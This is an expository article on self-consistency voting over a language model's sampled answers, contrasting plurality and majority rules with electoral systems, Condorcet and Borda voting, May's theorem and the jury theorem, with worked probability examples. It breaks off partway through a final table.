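# Plurality and majority in votes over a language model's sampled answers

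## How sampled answers are counted

A large language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. One common remedy is to ask many times and return the most frequent answer. Researchers call this method self-consistency or majority voting, and *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms. The word "majority" is loose here, because the winning answer usually needs only a plurality. In most electoral usage, a plurality is more votes than any rival has, while a majority is more than half the votes. An answer can win with 38 of 40 samples or with only 5, and a user who sees only the winner cannot tell which happened.

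### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes by adding tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, one after another. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. This process is called sampling, and each complete response it produces is a sample.

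A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model's raw score for token $j$ is $z_j$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If these are 60%, 30% and 10% for three candidate tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that at a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, either by keeping a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k) or by keeping the most likely tokens up to a set total probability (top-p).

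Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that sampling adds on purpose from variation in the computing system, which persists when sampling is switched off. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can return an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k. Anyone who samples such a model repeatedly has to accept the spread of answers that the provider's settings produce.

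### From a chain of reasoning to a vote

A model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers a hard question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called these intermediate steps a chain of thought and elicited them by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers have since built this behavior into the models. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models as examples where reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, encourages long reasoning. Each token in the chain is drawn at random, so two chains that differ at an early word can end in different answers.

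Different chains of reasoning can also end at the same answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced self-consistency, gives an example about a 60-mile bicycle trip. The rider stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding produced a chain that subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave the correct answer, 25. The hope behind self-consistency is that correct chains, even when their steps differ, agree on an answer more often than mistaken chains do.

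A program must separate the answers from the reasoning before it can count them. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to finish with the words "The answer is", and for arithmetic their parser took the first number after that phrase. In the general case described by Hariri and colleagues, the parser splits each output into a reasoning trace and an answer, and an output without a readable answer does not count as a vote. Whoever runs the count must also decide which answers to treat as the same, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

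The method then has three steps. The user prompts the model to reason, draws $m$ samples independently, and returns the most frequent final answer. If $a_i$ is the answer extracted from sample $i$, the returned answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$. $\arg\max$ selects the answer with the most votes. Each sample has one vote, however long or persuasive its reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole output, adjusted for length. With Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain count 74.4%.

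Discarding the reasoning has a statistical purpose. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is the total over all the chains $r$ that lead there:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

The model's mode is the answer with the highest total probability, summed over all the chains that end in it. Suppose the likeliest chain has a probability of 10% and is the only one that ends in the answer 40, while eight other chains, each with a probability of 5%, end in 25. The mode is then 25, with a total probability of 40%. Greedy decoding can miss the mode because it follows only one chain. The share of samples that end in an answer directly estimates that answer's total probability.

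The formula for $\hat{a}$ does not require the winning count to exceed $m/2$. Wang and colleagues still call the operation a "majority vote", and the name is still common. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) also use it in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, but explain that the rule is "plain plurality". When only two answers are possible and the number of votes is odd, the distinction makes no practical difference because the leading answer always has more than half the votes. It matters with three or more possible answers, because one can then win without a majority.

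*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) calculates how much the choice between plurality and majority can matter when nine responses are drawn at random from 20 stored ones, eight of which give the correct answer. The correct answer has a majority in 20.5% of draws, regardless of what the other 12 responses contain. It wins a plurality in 20.5% of draws if the 12 wrong responses all agree and in 97.8% if they are all different, with ties broken at random. Real data lie between these extremes. Across 104 combinations of model and task, with nine votes per question, Gui and colleagues found that the correct answer won a plurality more often than it held a majority, by a median of 5.78 percentage points, so requiring a majority would have rejected those additional correct answers.

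### One tally, counted two ways

Suppose that 40 samples on the bicycle question had split as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Answer (miles) | Votes | Vote share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25 | 16 | 40% |
| 40 | 9 | 22.5% |
| 45 | 8 | 20% |
| 35 | 7 | 17.5% |

An answer's vote share is its votes divided by all the votes counted. The answer 25 has 16 of the 40 votes, or 40%, and is the plurality winner. It leads the runner-up, the answer 40, by 7 votes, or 17.5 percentage points. The remaining 24 samples, or 60%, gave some answer other than 25. A majority would take 21 votes, because 20 is exactly half, so 25 is five votes short, but self-consistency still returns it because the method requires only a plurality.

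A plurality rule would also accept a winner with much weaker support. With four different answers in 40 samples, 11 votes can be enough to win if the others get 10, 10 and 9. If the answers scatter completely, two votes win against 38 answers with one vote each. Requiring a majority excludes such cases but does not guarantee a wide lead. A split of 21 to 19 gives the winner a majority and a margin of two votes, whereas the leader in the table has no majority but a margin of seven. A rule based on vote share can therefore accept a tally that a rule based on margin rejects, and vice versa.

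Weak models often produce no majority answer. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew five samples per maths question from two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The winning answer received an average of 42% of the votes for Qwen and 58% for Gemma. It fell short of a majority, with at most two of the five votes, on 72% of questions for Qwen and 47% for Gemma.

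When two or more answers tie for the largest count, the formula has no unique result and a further rule has to choose between them. Hariri and colleagues ask researchers to declare that rule in advance. Yang and colleagues prefer the tied answer whose samples the model rated more probable, Gui and colleagues break ties at random, and Sakai and colleagues score a tie in their majority-vote baseline as an error. If five votes split 2–2–1 and the correct answer is among the leaders, random tie-breaking earns half a point on average, the Sakai convention earns nothing, and the probability rule earns either a full point or none. Such ties are more likely in samples of five than in samples of 40, so published accuracies for very small samples depend partly on how researchers handle ties, not just on the model.

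### The method in 2022 and now

Wang and colleagues tested voting when models often made mistakes in school arithmetic. They drew 40 samples per question and compared the vote with a single greedy chain. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, and they noted that 5 or 10 samples capture most of the gain. The method needed no extra training and no second model to check the answers, which helps explain why it spread. These figures are now of historical interest, since the models are long out of date.

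The method is still widely used. Sakai and colleagues call sampling and voting "now standard practice for reasoning tasks", and Yang and colleagues describe it as the prevailing method for deployed models. Its main drawback is the computation it requires, because 40 samples take roughly 40 times as much as one. In *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Feng, Alonso and colleagues judge that applying it naively to whole datasets takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Their variant draws more samples for some questions than for others and needs on average 6.8 times fewer than the existing schemes they compared it with.

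The benefit of extra samples depends on the model and the task. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the Pro version went from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several documents, the smaller Flash-Lite version gained 0.4 points from 20 samples. The study is small, and it used a second model to pick the most consistent answer, whereas self-consistency counts the answers, so it is only indirect evidence about the vote. It does show how little voting can add when a model is nearly always right the first time. Weak models do not reliably benefit either. Yang and colleagues tested eight combinations of small model, numerical precision and dataset. Voting over five samples beat greedy decoding by 1.5 to 7 points in seven cases and lost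 to it by 3 points in the eighth.

### What the leading answer establishes

A reader of the table above might have three questions about the answer 25, and the count is relevant to each in a different way.

The most common answer in the sample may not be the model's mode, the answer it is most likely to give. The 40 responses are a small sample of those the model could give, and another 40 might split differently. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if one answer is strictly the most probable, the vote settles on it as independent samples accumulate, and does so sooner when its true margin is wider. More sampling can therefore identify the mode to any desired confidence. The mode depends on the prompt and sampling settings as well as the model, so changing the temperature can change it.

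*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier" because additional votes make the mode, the model's most frequent answer, more certain to win whether or not it is correct. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this limit on stored answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, with 256 samples for each MATH-500 problem. The correct answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems but was the most frequent answer on only 45%, and the vote's accuracy barely changed after about 64 samples. The correct answer made up more than half of the model's responses on only 20% of the problems. On more than half of the problems that the vote got right, therefore, the model was usually wrong, but its errors were scattered over many different answers.

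Whether an answer is reliable enough to act on depends on how likely it is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do. If acting on a correct answer gains one unit, acting on a wrong one loses nine, and doing nothing gains or loses nothing, then acting is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be correct. A vote share of 90% does not establish this, because it measures how often the model gives that answer. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, give the example of an emergency department where a model's score decides how soon a patient sees a doctor. Their method limits the risk of wrongly certifying an answer as the model's mode, and they state that this guarantee is distinct from correctness. A hospital could be nearly certain which score the model is most likely to give and still not know how often that score is wrong.

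Yang and colleagues found that when a vote over five sampled answers replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one, the winner had at most two votes in 80–90% of cases. A rule requiring three of five votes would have prevented most of these errors. But the winner also had at most two votes on 47% to 84% of all questions, depending on the model and its numerical precision. In three of the four set-ups, the rule would have left more than half of the questions unanswered.

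## What elections do when the leader has no majority

A rule that requires a majority needs a second rule for cases without one. Someone sampling a language model can leave the question unanswered in such cases, but a country cannot leave its presidency vacant for long. Constitutions therefore provide several ways to choose a winner when every candidate has less than half the votes. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have studied how these methods can elect a candidate whom most voters oppose.

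### More than half of what?

British writers often call a plurality a relative majority, and some American writers use "plurality" only when the leader has less than half the votes. A simple majority usually means more than half of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, although some writers on international law use the term for a plurality. An absolute majority is also more than half, but often of a larger group, such as all the members of a parliament. A supermajority is a required share above one half, such as two thirds. In Britain, "majority" can also mean the winner's lead over the runner-up. Sadiq Khan won the London mayoralty in 2024 with 43.8% of the vote and, in this sense, a majority of about 275,000.

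Whether a motion has a majority depends on the total used to calculate its share. Suppose an assembly has 100 members and 80 attend, of whom 38 vote yes, 32 vote no and 10 abstain. The motion has the support of 54.3% of those voting, 47.5% of those present and 38% of all members. It passes if the rules require a majority of the votes cast, but fails if they require a majority of those present or of all members.

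An "absolute majority" can be counted out of different totals. A French president needs an absolute majority of the votes cast, according to the English text of the *Constitution of the French Republic* (1958) on Legislationline. Argentina's Congress can remove the chief of cabinet by an absolute majority of the members of each chamber, under the constitution as printed in the Argentine government's *Compendio Electoral 2017* (2017). Costa Rica's legislature can take a bill back from a committee by an absolute majority of the deputies present, according to the Tribunal Supremo de Elecciones' edition of the *Constitución Política de la República de Costa Rica*.

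The denominator can even change for a single decision. If Costa Rica's president suspends certain constitutional rights while the legislature is in recess, the deputies must meet within 48 hours, and the suspension lapses unless two thirds of all members confirm it. If there is no quorum, the deputies meet again the next day with however many attend, and two thirds of those present is enough. In an assembly of 60 with 30 present, the requirement would fall from 40 votes to 20.

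Blank ballots raise the same issue in presidential elections. Argentina excludes them and counts only valid affirmative votes. If 5 of 100 ballots are blank, a leader with 44 votes has 44% of the ballots but 46.3% of the affirmative votes. A leader with more than 45% wins outright, and this one passes that threshold only if blanks are excluded.

### How the law picks a winner

Some countries elect the candidate with the most votes, even without a majority. *Choisir ensemble en classant les candidats* (2026), a French educational display about voting by Les Maths en Scène, gives as examples the presidencies of Iceland, Mexico and Venezuela and the parliamentary seats of Britain and Canada. According to the display, the method is easy to run but can elect divisive candidates who lack an absolute majority.

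France holds a runoff instead. If nobody wins an absolute majority, voters return fourteen days after the first ballot to choose between the two leading candidates still in the race. Unless the two tie, one of them receives more than half of the votes cast for them. The runoff therefore produces a majority over one particular rival, and a narrow first-round result can determine who that rival is. In 2002 the Socialist Lionel Jospin missed the second round by 0.683% of the votes cast. Observers had expected a very close final between Jospin and Jacques Chirac, according to teaching material from Appalachian State University. Chirac instead faced the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen and won overwhelmingly.

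In Costa Rica, a presidential slate wins in the first round with more than 40% of the valid votes, a share that the constitution calls a "majority". Otherwise the top two slates compete in a second election, and the one with more votes wins. If two slates tie with enough votes to win, the older presidential candidate takes office. The 40% threshold dates from 1936, but it did not lead to a second round until 2002.

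In Argentina, a presidential slate wins in the first round with more than 45% of the valid affirmative votes, or with at least 40% and a lead of more than ten percentage points over the runner-up. A result of 42% to 31% produces a winner, while 44% to 35% leads to a runoff even though the leader's share is higher. In October 2023 the economy minister, Sergio Massa, led Javier Milei by about 36% to 30%, as DW's *Argentina's Massa beats Milei in first-round vote* (2023) reported. Massa met neither condition, so the election went to a runoff. Milei won it with 55.7% of the vote after trailing by nearly 1.8 million votes in the first round, according to International IDEA's *Paradigm shift in Argentina’s politics with Milei’s presidential victory* (2023).

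If no candidate for US president wins a majority of the electoral votes, the House of Representatives chooses the president. In 1824 four candidates divided the 261 electoral votes. The National Archives' *1824 Electoral College Results* gives Andrew Jackson 99, John Quincy Adams 84, William Crawford 41 and Henry Clay 37. Jackson was 32 votes short of the 131 required. The House then chooses among the top three candidates, with one vote for each state, and the winner needs a majority of the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contingent Election of the President and Vice President by Congress* (2020). Clay, who had come fourth, supported Adams. Adams won 13 of the 24 states, the minimum needed, against 7 for Jackson and 4 for Crawford.

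The House had no duty to choose the candidate with the most electoral votes, but Jackson and his supporters still accused it of defying the will of the people, according to the National Archives' *Tally of electoral votes* (1998). Requiring a majority in the House can also delay the result. In 1801, after Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr had tied in the electoral vote, Jefferson had the support of 8 of 16 states and needed 9. The Congressional Research Service reports that he won on the 36th ballot.

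These rules would also give different results for the invented tally for the bicycle question, in which 16 of 40 samples gave the answer 25 and 9 gave the runner-up. A plurality rule accepts 25. Argentina's rule accepts it too, because it has exactly 40% of the votes and leads by 17.5 percentage points. Costa Rica's rule rejects it, because a winner there needs more than 40%. France would hold a runoff between the top two answers, and the American procedure would have someone else choose among the top three.

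### One electorate, three possible winners

The choice of rule can change the winner even when no voter's opinion changes. Suppose that 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

Under plurality voting, A wins with 40 votes. A runoff eliminates C, whose 25 supporters prefer B to A, so B wins by 60 to 40. The Costa Rican and Argentine rules would lead to the same runoff, because A has no more than 40% and leads by only five points. But C would beat either rival if the two faced each other alone:

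| Contest | Winner | Votes |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| A against B | B | 60–40 |
| A against C | C | 60–40 |
| B against C | C | 65–35 |

Social choice theorists call a candidate who beats every rival head to head the Condorcet winner, and one who loses to every rival the Condorcet loser. Here C is the Condorcet winner and A, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser. A two-candidate runoff cannot elect a Condorcet loser, because its winner has beaten the other finalist head to head. But it can eliminate the Condorcet winner in the first round, as it does here.

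A leads the first count because of vote splitting. Sixty voters prefer both B and C to A, but they divide their first choices 35 to 25. If either B or C withdrew, the other would beat A by 60 to 40. A would lose the runoff but still affects who wins it, because C would beat B if A withdrew. A lower threshold for winning outright does not reliably prevent the problem. If one of B's supporters switched to A, A would have 41% and win under Costa Rica's rule, although the other 59 voters ranked A last.

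The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda described this problem in *On elections by ballot*, a memoir published in 1784. In his example, 8 of 21 voters vote for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. A wins the plurality, yet the other 13 voters all prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third. He attributed the problem to voting for a single name, which does not show how the voter compares the other candidates.

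Condorcet made a similar argument in 1785 with an example of 60 voters, translated in *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2021). A is the first choice of 23 voters, B of 19 and C of 18, but C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19 in head-to-head comparisons. Condorcet concluded that the usual single-choice ballot was acceptable only if a winner needed more than half the votes and the voters did not have to elect someone on the spot. The second condition matters because requiring more than half the votes may leave the post unfilled for a time.

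### What a majority guarantees

Condorcet's remedy works because a candidate whom a majority ranks first always wins every head-to-head contest. Let there be $n$ voters, each with a complete ranking, and let $k$ of them rank candidate $M$ first, where $k > n/2$. Take any rival $R$. All $k$ of those voters prefer $M$ to $R$, so $M$ receives at least $k$ votes in a contest between the two. At most $n-k$ voters can prefer $R$, and

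$$n-k < \frac{n}{2} < k.$$

$M$ therefore beats $R$. Since $R$ could be any rival, $M$ beats them all, regardless of how the other voters rank the candidates or how many candidates there are.

A plurality winner without a majority can lose every head-to-head contest, as A does in the 100-voter example. A majority is sufficient to make a candidate the Condorcet winner but not necessary, since C wins both of its contests in that example with only 25 first choices. Plurality voting and the French, Costa Rican and Argentine rules all elect any candidate who has a majority of the valid first-choice votes, so they can disagree only when no candidate has one.

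Borda wanted a ballot that used the whole ranking. In his method, now called the Borda count, a voter's first choice among three candidates receives three points, the second two and the third one, and the highest total wins. In the 100-voter example, A scores 180, B 195 and C 225, so C wins. Borda also showed that the count ranks candidates in the same order as their total votes across all the head-to-head contests. In the example, those totals are 80, 95 and 125, each 100 less than the candidate's score.

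A majority does not guarantee victory under the Borda count. Barnett gives an election with 26 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---:|---|
| 14 | A, B, C, D |
| 8 | B, D, C, A |
| 4 | D, A, C, B |

A has 14 first choices, or 53.8%, and so beats every rival head to head. But if a first place earns four points and a last place earns one, A scores 76 and B scores 78. B wins because 22 voters put B first or second, while 8 put A last.

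Borda calculated how large a plurality must be before this cannot happen. Let $E$ voters rank $m$ candidates, and let $y$ of them put A first. In the worst case for A, everyone else puts A last and puts the same rival first, while A's own supporters all put that rival second. A then wins the Borda count only if

$$my + (E-y) > m(E-y) + (m-1)y,$$

which simplifies to

$$y > \frac{m-1}{m}E.$$

To be certain of winning a Borda count, a leader needs more than half of the first-choice votes with two candidates, more than two thirds with three, and more than three quarters with four. When there are as many candidates as voters, the leader needs every vote. Borda remarked that this would justify the way a northern nation elected its king, and a summary printed with the memoir identifies the nation as Poland. To rule out defeat in any head-to-head contest, a leader needs only more than half of the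 first-choice votes, however many candidates there are.

### May's theorem and its limits

When there are only two options, a much stronger case for majority voting is available. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the proof. Each voter prefers $x$, prefers $y$ or is indifferent, and the group's result is $x$, $y$ or a tie. The conditions are:

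- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes.
- It treats voters equally, so exchanging two voters' ballots changes nothing.
- It is neutral between the options, so if every voter reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- It responds positively to votes. If $x$ is winning or tied and one voter moves in favor of $x$, then $x$ wins.

Equal treatment means that only the number of voters on each side matters. Suppose the two sides are equal in number but the rule chooses $x$. If every voter reverses their preference, neutrality requires the result to become $y$. But the numbers on each side have not changed, so the result must still be $x$. This is a contradiction, so equal numbers must produce a tie. If one voter then moves in favor of $x$, positive response makes $x$ the winner, and further moves toward $x$ keep it the winner. By neutrality, the same reasoning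 applies to $y$.

This "simple majority" is more than half of the voters who express a preference. An option with three votes to two wins even if 95 other people are indifferent. With only two options, a simple majority is the same as more votes than the other side, so May's theorem supports plurality voting as much as majority voting.

A rule that requires two thirds for a change is not neutral. If 60 of 100 voters favor the change and 40 oppose it, the change fails. If all of them switch sides, it fails again, although neutrality would require it to pass. A different rule might require two thirds for either option and otherwise declare a tie. That rule is neutral but not positively responsive, because a 50 to 50 tie is still a tie after one voter switches sides and makes it 51 to 49. Someone who accepts a model's yes-or-no answer only when two thirds of the samples agree, and abstains otherwise,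 is using this second rule.

May's theorem does not single out one rule for three or more options. May suggested that a group could choose from a larger set by comparing the options in pairs. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Group preferences are not always transitive. If three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. Arrow added that plurality voting and adding up ranks both satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two options. Those conditions alone therefore cannot show that the leader ought to have a majority.

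### From voters to samples

Sampled answers can split votes just as candidates in an election can. If the two closest rivals in the bicycle tally, with 9 and 8 votes, were the same answer in different notations, merging them would give that answer 17 votes, one more than the leading answer, 25. An answer with more than half the votes cannot be overtaken this way, because all the other answers together have fewer votes.

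The results about head-to-head contests are harder to apply to sampled answers. A sampled answer of 25 does not show whether the model would favor 40 over 45, so an ordinary tally contains no head-to-head contests and cannot reveal a Condorcet winner. A researcher can ask the model to rank several answers, but that is a different procedure that collects a different kind of ballot. A runoff also requires new information. When an election eliminates C, C's voters can turn to B, but a finished sample has no second choice. The researcher has to prompt the model again with the two remaining answers, which may change how likely the model is to give each one. Unless the two tie, one will then get a majority, even if both are wrong.

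Voters also have interests in the result and a claim to equal influence over it, so discarding a citizen's ballot without good reason is an injustice. A model's samples have no such moral standing, and discarding a garbled output or giving some samples more weight than others wrongs nobody. Whether weighting helps is an empirical question. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM-540B's answers by probability, accuracy hardly changed. The moral case for neutrality between options is also weaker. A hospital might reasonably require more agreement before a model's answer delays a patient's treatment than before it speeds treatment up, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm.

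Counting votes can also settle an election. If the voters are the whole electorate, a result of 21 to 19 establishes which candidate has more support, and the law can make that candidate the winner. Forty samples that split the same way do not establish which answer the model gives most often, let alone which one is true, since the bicycle stops are 25 miles apart however the samples split. C's broad acceptability in the 100-voter example is a serious argument for electing C, but being a good compromise does not make an answer more accurate.

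Barnett describes voting theory as a small part of Condorcet's 1785 essay, which was mainly about how confident people could be that a jury, legislature or electorate had decided correctly. Condorcet assigned each voter a probability of being right and calculated the probability that the group would be right. This approach, which led to his jury theorem, suits sampled answers better than the theory of head-to-head contests does, because it treats each vote as evidence about the correct answer rather than as a preference.

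## When the most frequent answer is likely to be right

Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a group is more likely to be right than any one of its members. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of people vote. The theorem assumes that:

- each voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct answer, and $p$ is greater than one half;
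- the votes are independent, so that learning that one voter is right makes it no more or less likely that another is.

The probability that the majority is correct then rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how fast. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75.3% of the time with 11 voters, 92.6% with 51 and 97.9% with 101. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 73.7% of the time with 1,001 voters.

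Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the rise by adding two voters at a time. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing votes differ by one. If the correct answer trails by one vote, two correct votes rescue it, and if it leads by one, two wrong votes defeat it. For a group of $2m+1$ voters, the chance of a rescue minus the chance of a defeat is

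$$\binom{2m+1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1).$$

Going from one voter to three raises the group's accuracy when $p$, the probability that each voter is right, is above one half, and lowers it when $p$ is below one half. Accuracy rises from 60% to 64.8% if $p$ is 0.6, but falls from 40% to 35.2% if $p$ is 0.4.

### Whether samples meet the conditions

Independence is hard to defend for human voters. A secret ballot stops them from influencing one another, but the same misleading witness can still fool the whole jury, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Independence is easier to defend for samples from a language model. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) explain in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that repeated answers to one question are independent and equally likely to be correct if the model, prompt and settings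 stay fixed.

However, that probability depends on the question and is not guaranteed to be above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between assuming that votes are independent and assuming that voters are usually right. Votes become independent only when everything that influences them all is held fixed, but voters will usually be wrong in some of those fixed circumstances. Similarly, fixing the question makes a language model's samples independent, but there are some questions the model usually gets wrong.

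Voting can lower accuracy even when a model has a good average over many questions. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers two-option questions and is right 90% of the time on seven tenths of them and 40% of the time on the rest. One sample is right 75% of the time on average. A vote over five samples raises this to 78.9%, but adding more samples lowers it toward 70%, because the vote eventually gets all the easier questions right and all the harder ones wrong.

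### More than two options

With more than two options, the correct answer no longer needs a probability above one half to be the most likely winner. List and Goodin assume that voters choose independently among $k$ options with the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and that the correct option's probability is higher than that of each wrong option. They prove that the correct option is then more likely than any other to win a plurality, and that its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If the errors are spread evenly, any accuracy above $1/k$ is enough. If voters are right only 40% of the time, the correct option still meets the condition as long as each wrong option has a probability below 40%.

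The proof of the claim about a finite group compares pairs of tallies. The probability of a tally with counts $n_1, \dots, n_k$ out of $n$ votes is

$$\frac{n!}{n_1!\cdots n_k!}\;p_1^{n_1}\cdots p_k^{n_k}.$$

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* uses the same formula for sampled answers. For every tally that a wrong option wins, exchanging its count with the correct option's gives a tally that the correct option wins. The new tally is more likely because the fraction of factorials stays the same and the larger count now belongs to the option with the larger probability. The claim about large groups follows from the law of large numbers, since the vote shares settle near the underlying probabilities.

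The correct option can be the most likely winner and still have a poor chance of winning. List and Goodin found that when each voter has a 0.21 probability of choosing the correct option and probabilities of 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19 of choosing the others, the correct option wins outright 15.7% of the time with 11 voters and 30.8% with 301. When the probabilities are 0.35 for the correct option, 0.20 for one rival and 0.15 for each of three others, it wins outright 88.3% of the time with only 51 voters.

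How the errors are divided therefore matters as much as how many there are. Liu compares two cases with three options and the same single-vote accuracy. If that accuracy is 40% and all the errors fall on one wrong option, a vote over three samples is right 35.2% of the time, and its accuracy falls toward zero as more samples are added. If the errors divide equally between two wrong options and ties are broken at random, the vote is right 42.4% of the time, and its accuracy rises toward 100% with more samples.

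Full rankings would make the vote somewhat more accurate, but sampled answers don't include them. List and Goodin also simulated ballots that ranked three options, drawing each voter's lower choices in proportion to the same probabilities as the first choice. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 and 51 voters, plurality voting chose the correct option 66.6% of the time and the Borda count chose it 76.0% of the time.

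### Forty samples, counted exactly

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.40 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.15. Someone draws 40 samples. To find how often the correct answer wins, add up the probabilities of all the tallies in which its count $n_1$ is larger than each of the others:

$$P(\text{correct answer wins}) = \sum_{n_1 > n_2,\dots,n_5} \frac{40!}{n_1!\cdots n_5!}\;0.40^{n_1}\,0.15^{40-n_1}.$$

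The correct answer wins outright in 94.9% of tallies, ties for first place in about 2%, and trails in about 3%. The exact sum is worth computing because the general lower bound that *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* proves is too loose to guarantee anything in this case.

A majority requires at least 21 votes. The probability that the correct answer gets them is

$$\sum_{n_1=21}^{40}\binom{40}{n_1}\,0.40^{n_1}\,0.60^{40-n_1} = 7.4\%.$$

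A 50% rule would therefore reject about 92% of the tallies that the correct answer wins. It would also remove nearly every error, since a wrong answer gets a majority in fewer than one tally in a million. Without the rule, an answer that leads outright is already correct about 97% of the time. The rule would raise this to almost 100% but would leave about 93% of the tallies without an answer.

Drawing more samples makes a majority requirement even stricter. With 100 samples, the correct answer wins a plurality more than 99% of the time but a majority less than 2% of the time, because its share settles near 40%. Adding votes makes the result more reliable without making the vote more unanimous. Sasahara and colleagues give a two-option example in which each vote is right 90% of the time. With 20 votes, the majority is correct more than 99.999% of the time, yet each option gets at least two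 votes in about 61% of cases.

### What a lead is worth

These calculations start from known probabilities and ask what tallies will result. A user has a tally and wants to know whether its leader is correct. Suppose that there are $k$ options, each equally likely to be correct before any sampling. The model gives the correct one with probability $p$, and its errors are spread equally, so each wrong one has probability $(1-p)/(k-1)$. Let the leader have $n_1$ of $m$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$. If the leader is correct, the probability of the observed sequence of answers is

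$$p^{\,n_1}\left(\frac{1-p}{k-1}\right)^{m-n_1}.$$

If the runner-up is correct, $n_2$ takes the place of $n_1$. Dividing one expression by the other gives the odds that the leader rather than the runner-up is correct:

$$\left(\frac{p\,(k-1)}{1-p}\right)^{n_1-n_2}.$$

The total number of samples cancels out, and so do the votes for other answers, which are equally probable whichever of the two is correct, so only the margin in votes is left. The quantity in brackets is greater than 1 exactly when $p$ is above $1/k$, which is List and Goodin's condition for evenly spread errors.

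With two options, the odds that the leader is correct are $(p/(1-p))^{n_1-n_2}$. If each vote is right 70% of the time, the leader in an 8–6 split has an 84.5% probability of being correct, according to Sasahara and colleagues. The formula gives the same probability for any two-vote lead, although the leader's share is 57% at 8–6, 100% at 2–0 and barely over half at 101–99. Grossi (2021) explains in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that the majority answer is also the maximum-likelihood choice, the one that makes the observed votes most probable.

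Take $p = 0.4$ and $k = 5$, as in the 40-sample example. The quantity in brackets is then $0.4 \times 4/0.6$, so each extra vote of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.67. The table applies this to four tallies, including the invented bicycle tally with a fifth possible answer that no sample gave.

| Tally | Leader's share | Margin in votes | Odds against the runner-up | Probability that the leader is correct |
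|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5–2–1–1–1 | 50% | 3 | 19 to 1 | 90% |
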